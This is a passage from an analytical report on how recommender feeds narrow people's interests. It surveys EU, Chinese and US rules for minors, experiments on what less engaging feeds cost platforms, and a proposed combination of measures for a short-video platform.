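European regulators began with recommendations in the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), which explain how platforms should protect minors under Article 28 of the DSA. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers them the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from explicit input, such as chosen preferences and survey answers. The guidelines recommend that platforms prefer explicit input and that a minor's feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed. The recommendation on feedback addresses the fault that the Commission has since alleged in TikTok's "not interested" button.

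Mondaq's *European Commission Issues DSA Guidance On Protecting Children Online* says that, under the guidelines, platforms should adjust their recommenders so that children don't get stuck in rabbit holes, and turn off autoplay, push notifications and communication "streaks" by default. The guidelines are voluntary, and the European Commission says following them doesn't guarantee compliance with the DSA. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wanted the guidelines to go further and require recommenders to optimise for long-term user value.

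The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would turn much of this into binding law. Mondaq's *EU Kids Act* sets out the duties for recommenders on social networks and video-sharing platforms. For users under 18, the platform would have to:

- give priority to the preferences they state
- turn off, by default, recommendations based on implicit engagement signals
- stop using personal data collected outside the service
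- avoid exposing them to risky information, including where the risk comes from repetition
- let them adjust the recommender, reset it, and choose at least one option without profiling

The second duty matters most because it changes the feed of a teenager who never opens the settings. Suppose a 16-year-old chooses football, cooking and history when she joins, then lingers over dieting videos. Today's feeds would show her more dieting videos. Under the proposal, her default feed would still follow the three subjects she chose. But stated preferences can also be narrow. If she had chosen only football, the default feed would show her football, so a regulator would still have to check whether the platform offered her anything new.

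The proposal also limits who can hold an account. Children under 13 could not have one. At 13 and 14 they could use a limited account that a guardian sets up, for at most an hour a day, and from 15 they could open their own. The proposal applies these limits to services with features it treats as risky, including recommendation based on profiling and interfaces that allow uninterrupted viewing. A platform could presumably give younger teenagers accounts on a version without any of those features, so the rule creates a commercial reason to build an unprofiled feed that people enjoy.

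The KIDS Act would also cover small companies, unlike the DSA's rules on systemic risk. The largest platforms would have to submit a compliance plan and pay for an independent audit. According to National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act*, the Commission would have 30 days from opening proceedings to issue preliminary findings and would aim for a final decision within 90 days. Specific duties should make cases quicker than the DSA investigation of TikTok, because checking whether a setting is off is easier than checking whether a safeguard is effective.

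The text could change considerably before it becomes law. Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that in autumn 2025 a committee of the European Parliament called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors. The full Parliament then voted 483 to 82 to adopt a resolution on protecting minors online. Its members may therefore push for a stricter rule than a default that users can change.

### China's rules for everyone

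China is the main exception to the focus on children. Its Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover users of every age. Article 8 forbids algorithms that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. Article 17 requires platforms to offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendation. If a user turns it off, the platform must stop providing it immediately. Platforms must also let users choose or delete the tags that describe them.

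Article 12 addresses narrowing more directly still, by encouraging platforms to remove duplicates and spread out similar items, much as TikTok's dispersion does. From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration and three other authorities campaigned against "information cocoons", the Chinese term for feeds that enclose people in a narrow range of content. They told platforms to vary their recommendations more and banned them from pushing highly similar content to keep people hooked.

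The campaign is evidence that the authorities have acted on the rules, but not that feeds or users' interests became more varied. Finding that out would require measuring the same feeds before and after. Where no other law sets a higher penalty, fines are capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is tiny for a large platform. Regulators can also suspend a service's updates, which is probably a much more serious threat.

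China's rules also show a danger in letting a government correct people's feeds. Article 6 requires platforms to uphold "mainstream" values and spread what the authorities call "positive energy". A platform could obey both parts by showing each person more subjects but the same official opinions on all of them. The population's values would then become more alike even though individual feeds looked more varied.

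### Age checks, privacy and access to information

A platform can't withhold a personalised feed from minors unless it knows which users are minors, so these laws also affect adults. If one user in ten is a minor, the platform may have to check the ages of nine adults for every minor it protects. Age checks can also be wrong. If a platform with nine million adult users and one million minors misjudged 3% of each group, it would deny the personalised feed to 270,000 adults until they appealed, and still give it to 30,000 minors.

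The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that platforms would have to collect more information about everybody. Its associate director of state affairs, Rindala Alajaji, warned that AB 1709 could endanger online anonymity and expose both teenagers and adults to surveillance, according to Mint's *Meta, Google and TikTok sue California over new law*. Da Costa found no report that the companies' lawsuits challenge the age-verification duty, so the checks could remain even if courts strike down the feed restrictions.

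One reply is that a platform can check age without learning who someone is. The EU guidelines encourage a "double-blind" method, in which a third party verifies a person's age and issues a digital token that shows only whether she is above the threshold. The platform receives the token but not her identity, and the third party doesn't learn where she uses it. The European Commission also says platforms must not keep the data for other purposes, and that asking people their age isn't enough. New York requires at least one alternative to government ID, and companies must delete the information immediately after the check, except where the law requires them to keep it.

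These safeguards address much of the privacy objection if companies follow them, but not all of it. People can't easily confirm that a company has deleted their data, and some adults will avoid a check however well it protects them. A law could avoid the problem by giving everyone the unpersonalised feed by default, although platforms would then lose more revenue and probably have a stronger free-speech argument.

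Opponents also worry about what teenagers would lose. Alajaji points out that young people have used social media to organise movements such as March for Our Lives. Meta says California's law would force it either to remove features that keep teenagers' experiences age-appropriate or to cut thousands of teenagers off from family and friends, according to Boston 25 News' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*. Google says personalised recommendations help young viewers find suitable videos.

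The claim about family and friends seems exaggerated, since the law lets under-16s keep their accounts. The loss of discovery is a more serious problem. A gay teenager in a small town may not know which accounts to follow, and the journalist Ellie House learned something important about herself from recommendations she hadn't asked for. Teenagers can still search, but that helps only those who know what to look for. Google's point has some support, since Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than its algorithmic one. Platforms could reduce both problems by recommending the same varied selection to every teenager of a given age, drawn from content that editors have approved or that has high quality ratings. New York's rules would need to make clear that using age in this way doesn't count as personalisation.

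Companies also say that parents should decide. New York's law and SB 976 let parents consent to the personalised feed, so the objection has more force against AB 1709, which the companies say overrides parents' choices. Lennon Torres of the Heat Initiative, a campaign group, replies that the companies are defending "a business model that profits from keeping kids scrolling". That may be true, but it doesn't answer the constitutional argument, because the First Amendment also protects speech for profit.

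### What adults keep

Maya is an adult, so the American laws and the KIDS Act would not change her playlists, though her music service might have to ask her age. Even at 16 she might not have benefited. New York's definition covers media that users make or share, and an ordinary music service plays recordings licensed from labels. One law firm, writing in Mondaq's *New York Becomes First State To Restrict Addictive Social Media Features*, thinks the law could apply to some streaming services, but that would depend on how much of their content comes from users.

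The laws' stated purpose also differs from preventing narrowing. The New York Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James and Governor Hochul Release Final SAFE for Kids Act*, justifies the rules by linking algorithmic feeds to depression, anxiety, and eating and sleep disorders. A court that weighs the restriction against that purpose will ask whether it improves teenagers' health. Evidence that it broadened their interests might be irrelevant. Legislators who wanted to protect adults' range of values would need a separate argument, which would be harder to win because adults lack the special legal protection given to children and the state would be overriding adults' choices instead of children's.

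When a New Yorker turns 18, a platform can switch her from the feed she chose to a personalised one without asking a parent. The years of protection may still matter afterwards if people form most of their tastes in adolescence, but if tastes remain easy to change, the law only delays the personalised feed's effect on them. Legislators could make the switch less abrupt by requiring platforms to keep the old feed until the user picks the new one.

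Researchers could use New York's start date, 25 January 2027, to find out. They could ask teenagers in New York and in a neighbouring state without such a law what they care about and why, once before that date and again a year or two later. Suppose the average number of effective interests fell from 5.0 to 4.9 in New York and from 5.0 to 4.6 in the neighbouring state. The difference of 0.3 would be an estimate of what the law had preserved. It would probably understate the effect of the feed itself, because some parents will consent and some teenagers will get past the age check. The comparison would fail if platforms changed their feeds for teenagers nationwide, so researchers would need to record what both groups saw.

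## Weighing the costs and choosing a combination of measures

Most of the measures described so far would make a feed less engaging, at least at first. A platform that relies on advertising earns less when people spend less time on it, and they may spend that time on rival platforms instead. Somebody also has to decide what the feed should favour instead of engagement.

### What a less engaging feed costs

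Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured the effects of hiding toxic text from social media feeds. They had 742 people install a browser extension that recorded their desktop use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group, using a classifier meant to catch any text that at least three in ten readers would call toxic. Over six weeks, it hid about 7% of the posts, comments and replies that this group would have seen.

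People who saw less toxic text spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9.2%. They saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter, a loss the researchers valued at about $440 in total. Revenue can therefore fall faster than viewing time. These people also wrote less toxic text themselves, though the platforms don't earn anything directly from this benefit.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a much bigger change on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For a random 2 million users, the platform replaced its personalised feed with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept the normal feed. Over a month, the random feed cut views of toxic posts by 27% and time on the platform by 35%.

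How much time people stop spending on a platform seems to depend on how much of the feed changes. Piccardi and colleagues moved down about a tenth of the posts in people's feeds and detected no loss of time, and the five rankings in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* changed daily use by seconds. Some moderation may even increase revenue. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) quotes an earlier study by Jiménez-Durán, in which reporting hateful posts made the people those posts attacked more active. He concluded that moderation slightly raises advertising revenue.

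A measure that hurts the platform does not necessarily hurt its users. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet participants did not ask for less money to read such posts again, and there were signs that they wanted more to read a hateful one. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Jiménez-Durán show how an ad-funded platform can profit from content that harms its users if the content keeps them there. In their model, harmful content makes people less willing to pay, so a subscription service has no such incentive unless network effects keep its users from leaving. If Maya pays for her music service, correcting her playlists should cost the service less than a similar correction would cost TikTok.

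### Short tests and the break-even point

Kalra's experiment lasted a month and the one that hid toxic text lasted six weeks, but platforms care more about longer-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a one-day workshop. Short tests usually get the direction of the long-term effect right. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

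The exceptions are mostly a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality. The effects of YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's removal of quality terms both reversed over time. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the platform at first but more after a year. The exception most relevant to narrowing is an experiment in which YouTube diversified the recommendations on its home page. More people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* links Pinterest users' deep engagement with varied content to their later return, though this is only a correlation.

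The workshop participants also warned that published work overstates how common reversals are, because they make better stories. A platform that expects to recover its losses should therefore work out how large the recovery would have to be. If a change cuts each user's time by a share c, the number of active users has to grow by

1/(1 − c) − 1

to keep total time constant. For a cut of 4%, this is 1/0.96 − 1, or about 4.2%. With 100 users at 50 minutes a day, the total is 5,000 minutes. At 48 minutes each, the platform needs 104.2 users to reach the same total.

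Even if those users eventually stay, a short test will miss most of them. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. The table assumes that the remaining gap to the final size continues to halve every month, and that the 4% cut appears at once and stays the same.

| Time since the change | Growth in daily users | Total time |
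|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1% | −2.9% |
| 1 month | 2.1% | −2.0% |
| 3 months | 3.6% | −0.5% |
| 6 months | 4.1% | −0.1% |

A firm that decided after two weeks would reject a change that was going to pay for itself.

However, a 4.2% increase is a lot to expect. Kuaishou considered a 0.021% gain in weekly retention highly significant, and Pinterest's model for return visits raised total time by 0.39%, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain*. A platform that already keeps 97 of every 100 users for a year would need to keep 101, so it could break even only by attracting new people. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down only 0.5% at three weeks and later recovered. Small corrections may well pay for themselves, but large ones will probably lose money, since a platform would need 54% more users to offset a cut as deep as the one in Kalra's experiment.

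### Why one platform may not act alone

When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic text on three platforms, people spent 1.8 more minutes a day (22%) on websites the extension didn't alter. Much of the extra time went to other social media such as Reddit. In Kalra's experiment, the users who had watched the most toxic posts cut back their use the most, and they reported spending more time on other apps.

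Suppose two video platforms each get 30 minutes a day from the same people. If only one improves its feed, it loses 1.2 minutes, 0.8 of them to its rival. If both make the same change, users have no more engaging feed to switch to, and each platform loses only 0.4 minutes. Each might therefore agree to the change only if the other makes it too. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (Jannach, Said and colleagues, 2024) suggests that balanced content could instead set a platform apart in the market, as it does for some newspapers, but offers no data.

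Users face a similar problem. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw a random payment for some of them and offer it only if it was at least what the student had asked for. A student who exaggerated could miss a payment she would have accepted.

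The students first said how much they would need to be paid to leave the platform while everyone else stayed. They then said how much they would need if all the other participants at their university were offered money to leave too. Finally, they said whether they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants, including themselves, to leave together. The researchers promised to carry out this joint deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. The averages below are for people who used the platform and come from the same team's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

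| Choice | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| Leave while others are offered money to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use something they would prefer not to exist because being the only one without it is worse. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying on it, named by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The team ran the same test on map apps, which have no social side, and found no trap.

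The result is striking but less certain than the averages suggest. Under the payment method, 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on TikTok's existence, but only 33% said so when the researchers asked directly. For Instagram, the figures were 46% under the payment method and 57% when asked directly. The participants were all students, whose friends are unusually concentrated in one place. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

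If the trap is real, heavy use is poor evidence that people benefit from a platform. The trap may also weaken the financial reward for improving a feed, because people who stay for their friends will put up with a bad one, and a better one may not retain many more of them. But the students put a price on the existence of a whole platform, so the experiment doesn't show that they would pay for a more varied feed. Researchers could ask the same three questions about a change in ranking, applied first to one student's feed and then to the feeds of everyone at her university.

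### Common rules and small firms

A rule that binds all the large platforms prevents rivals from profiting when one platform improves its feed. It can also give people a collective change that no one person could achieve by leaving. Bursztyn and colleagues favour narrow rules aimed at features that make life worse for people who stay away. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without an account. They also suggest changing the default number and type of notifications. They are less keen on broad restrictions for adults, because many people in their sample wanted the platforms to exist.

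They find the case for a tax on use harder to judge, because shrinking a platform hurts the people who remain on it and helps those who stay off it. They also don't think breaking up large companies would necessarily help. That would depend on how much a larger network benefits its users compared with how much it harms people outside it, and on which platforms people would treat as substitutes.

Rules cost small firms more per user. If a yearly audit and risk report cost €1 million, a platform with 100 million users pays one cent per user, while one with 500,000 pays €2. Small firms also can't measure as much. Testing whether fewer users end up in rabbit holes can require 11,000 people in each group, more than some services have. A new platform may depend on its recommender more than an established one does, because its users have no friends there yet.

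It makes more sense to divide the duties by firm size than to exempt small firms altogether. A full exemption would give people who want the old kind of feed somewhere to go, and Kalra's experiment suggests they would go there. Every service can afford to save users' settings and let them switch off profiling, but it is reasonable to require long experiments and independent audits only of large services. A regulator could also publish tested survey questions and free software for measuring variety, so that small firms don't have to develop their own.

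### Who chooses the values

Correcting a feed also steers people. An engineer who adds folk songs to Maya's playlist has decided that she ought to hear some, and she may not have asked for help. Kalra's results partly support this objection. Users who received random posts shared a larger proportion of the toxic ones they saw, and their political attitudes after the experiment were indistinguishable from those of the control group. This suggests that the old feed had been catering to existing tastes at least as much as creating them. A correction can also be too broad. Participants in the survey by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar clean one but a profane post more entertaining, and a toxicity filter would hide both.

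Defenders of correction reply that no ranking is neutral, because something has to come first. Even a random feed favours whoever uploads the most. In Kalra's experiment, the people who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts saw about 13 a month with a random feed, instead of 10. The reply seems right, but it shows only that somebody must choose a ranking, not who that should be or that all influence is equally acceptable. Maya has more say over a default she can see and change than over a weight she has never heard of.

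*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray and colleagues, points out that conflicts arise between people as well as between values. A feed affects its users, the creators who depend on it, the platform, and people who never use it, and what is good for each user may be bad for society. The paper lists a fair process for settling such conflicts among the field's open problems.

Letting each user choose respects people most, but few users open their settings, and those who state a preference about politics tend to ask for content from their own side. Individual choice also can't settle matters that depend on what others do. For example, a student who deletes TikTok still can't choose a campus where nobody else uses it.

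A panel of citizens could choose the default settings for users who don't choose their own. A regulator would draw the panel's members by lot, pay them for their time, and have them hear evidence before they recommended how to trade variety against relevance. But whoever picks the questions and the experts can influence the recommendation, and a platform could ignore it. The recommendation would also depend on who sat on the panel. The mostly American workshop that helped Stray and colleagues compile their list of values drew about 40 people. Of the 29 who described themselves in a survey beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. The organisers expected the American bias and added ideas from African philosophy and feminist ethics, which is better than nothing but doesn't give anyone from those traditions a vote. Drawing names by lot would make the mix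 of professions more representative, but a panel drawn from one country would still represent only that country.

Legislation has the clearest mandate and binds every competitor at once. But it is slow, the First Amendment limits it in the United States, and a government can use it to promote its own views, as China does with its rule on "mainstream" values.

Since each procedure has a different weakness, it seems best to split the decision among legislators, panels and users. Legislators can require platforms to measure variety, disclose their weights and make changes reversible, none of which depends on whose values are right. Panels can recommend defaults, and users can overrule them. Some paternalism remains, because a default that protects variety treats variety as good. Some people live well with a single passion, so a listener who asks for only techno should get it.

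### Comparing the measures

The evidence ratings in the table are judgments. They cover only whether a measure has its intended immediate effect, because no experiment has shown that any of these measures keeps people's values broad.

| Measure | What it corrects | Evidence | Main cost | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers and quality ratings in the score | Ranking that mistakes clicks for what people want | Moderate | Viewing time, at least at first | Platform, or a regulator as a remedy |
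| Less hostile or bridging content | Anger between political groups | Moderate, with small effects | Someone must judge content | Platform |
| Penalties for preference shifts and path-specific objectives | The system's incentive to steer users | Simulations only | Near-random data and a model of users' tastes | Platform |
| Longer tests, judged partly by new users | A firm's habit of selecting rankers that steer | Good for longer tests, none for using new users | Slower launches | Platform |
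| Calibration and minimum shares | Small interests dropping out of the feed | Good for what people see | Some relevance | Platform |
| Buttons, topic settings and written requests | Wrong guesses about the user | Mixed, and many controls are weak | The user's effort | Platform or legislature |
| Feed without profiling by default | Personalisation itself | Mixed | Much less viewing time, and sometimes worse content | Legislature |
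| Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default | Overuse | Weak for narrowing | Advertising income and convenience | Legislature, regulator or court settlement |
| Risk reports, audits and data access | Outsiders' lack of knowledge | Weak so far | Staff and audit fees | Legislature and regulator |
| Limits on feeds for minors | Profiling during adolescence | None yet on range of interests | Age checks and lost discoveries | Legislature |

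### A combination for one video platform

Suppose a short-video platform has 20 million users and makes money from advertising. Its ranker predicts how much of each video a person will watch and doesn't plan ahead. The company uses two-week tests to choose between rankers. Few users follow their friends there, so people can leave easily, and most videos have nothing to do with politics.

The company should first change the score. It would halve the weight on viewing time, add a prediction of whether the person will say the video was worth watching, and make "not interested" count for more than a long view. It would then keep each feed varied by calibrating it to a mix of the person's older history and the subjects she has searched for, plus a little of everything else. A visible control would let her widen the mix, narrow it or switch off profiling, and the app would remember her choice.

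The company would also have to change how it selects rankers, or its own tests would gradually undo the other measures. It would run tests for six months and, before choosing a winner, show each ranker's recommendations to new users whose tastes the test hadn't affected. It could leave out preference-shift penalties, because a one-step ranker has little incentive to steer users' tastes and the company has no reliable model of how tastes change. Bridging would do little for a feed of cooking and football. A default without profiling would probably cost too much for a platform acting alone.

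Extra variety can backfire if it leads the recommender to promote the wrong content. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a large short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed. In the week of the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the clips stopped. Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated viewers' interest in celebrity videos and began recommending more of them after people watched the clips. On the invented platform, adding a few history videos for balance could lead the ranker to predict that someone will watch sensational war footage for hours. The company should therefore check both what people watch during the boost and what the feed recommends after the boost ends.

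The company should decide how much total viewing time it can accept losing before it starts. If it expects viewing time per user to fall by 4% and can accept a 2% loss of total time, it needs about 2.1% more daily users after six months. Missing that target would mean that the platform can't sustain the change alone, which is an argument for a rule covering all platforms, but it would not show that the change had not benefited users.

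To test a combination of measures, the company would keep a holdout group on the old ranking for two years and have independent researchers measure the breadth of what people in each group care about. Suppose the company decides that the smallest worthwhile benefit is a 0.05 standard deviation increase in breadth. With 6,400 people finishing in each group, the margin of error is about 0.035. If the new group came out only 0.01 ahead, the plausible values would run from −0.025 to 0.045. Because all of these are below 0.05, the combination would have failed, even if people's feeds had become far more varied. It would also have failed if individuals had come to care about more things but the whole population had converged on the same few interests.

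A third group, given a feed that never used profiles, would help to explain why the new feed failed. If this group cared about a wider range of things than both other groups, the old feed had narrowed what people cared about and the new one had not prevented it. If the range was the same in all three groups, there may have been no narrowing to correct.
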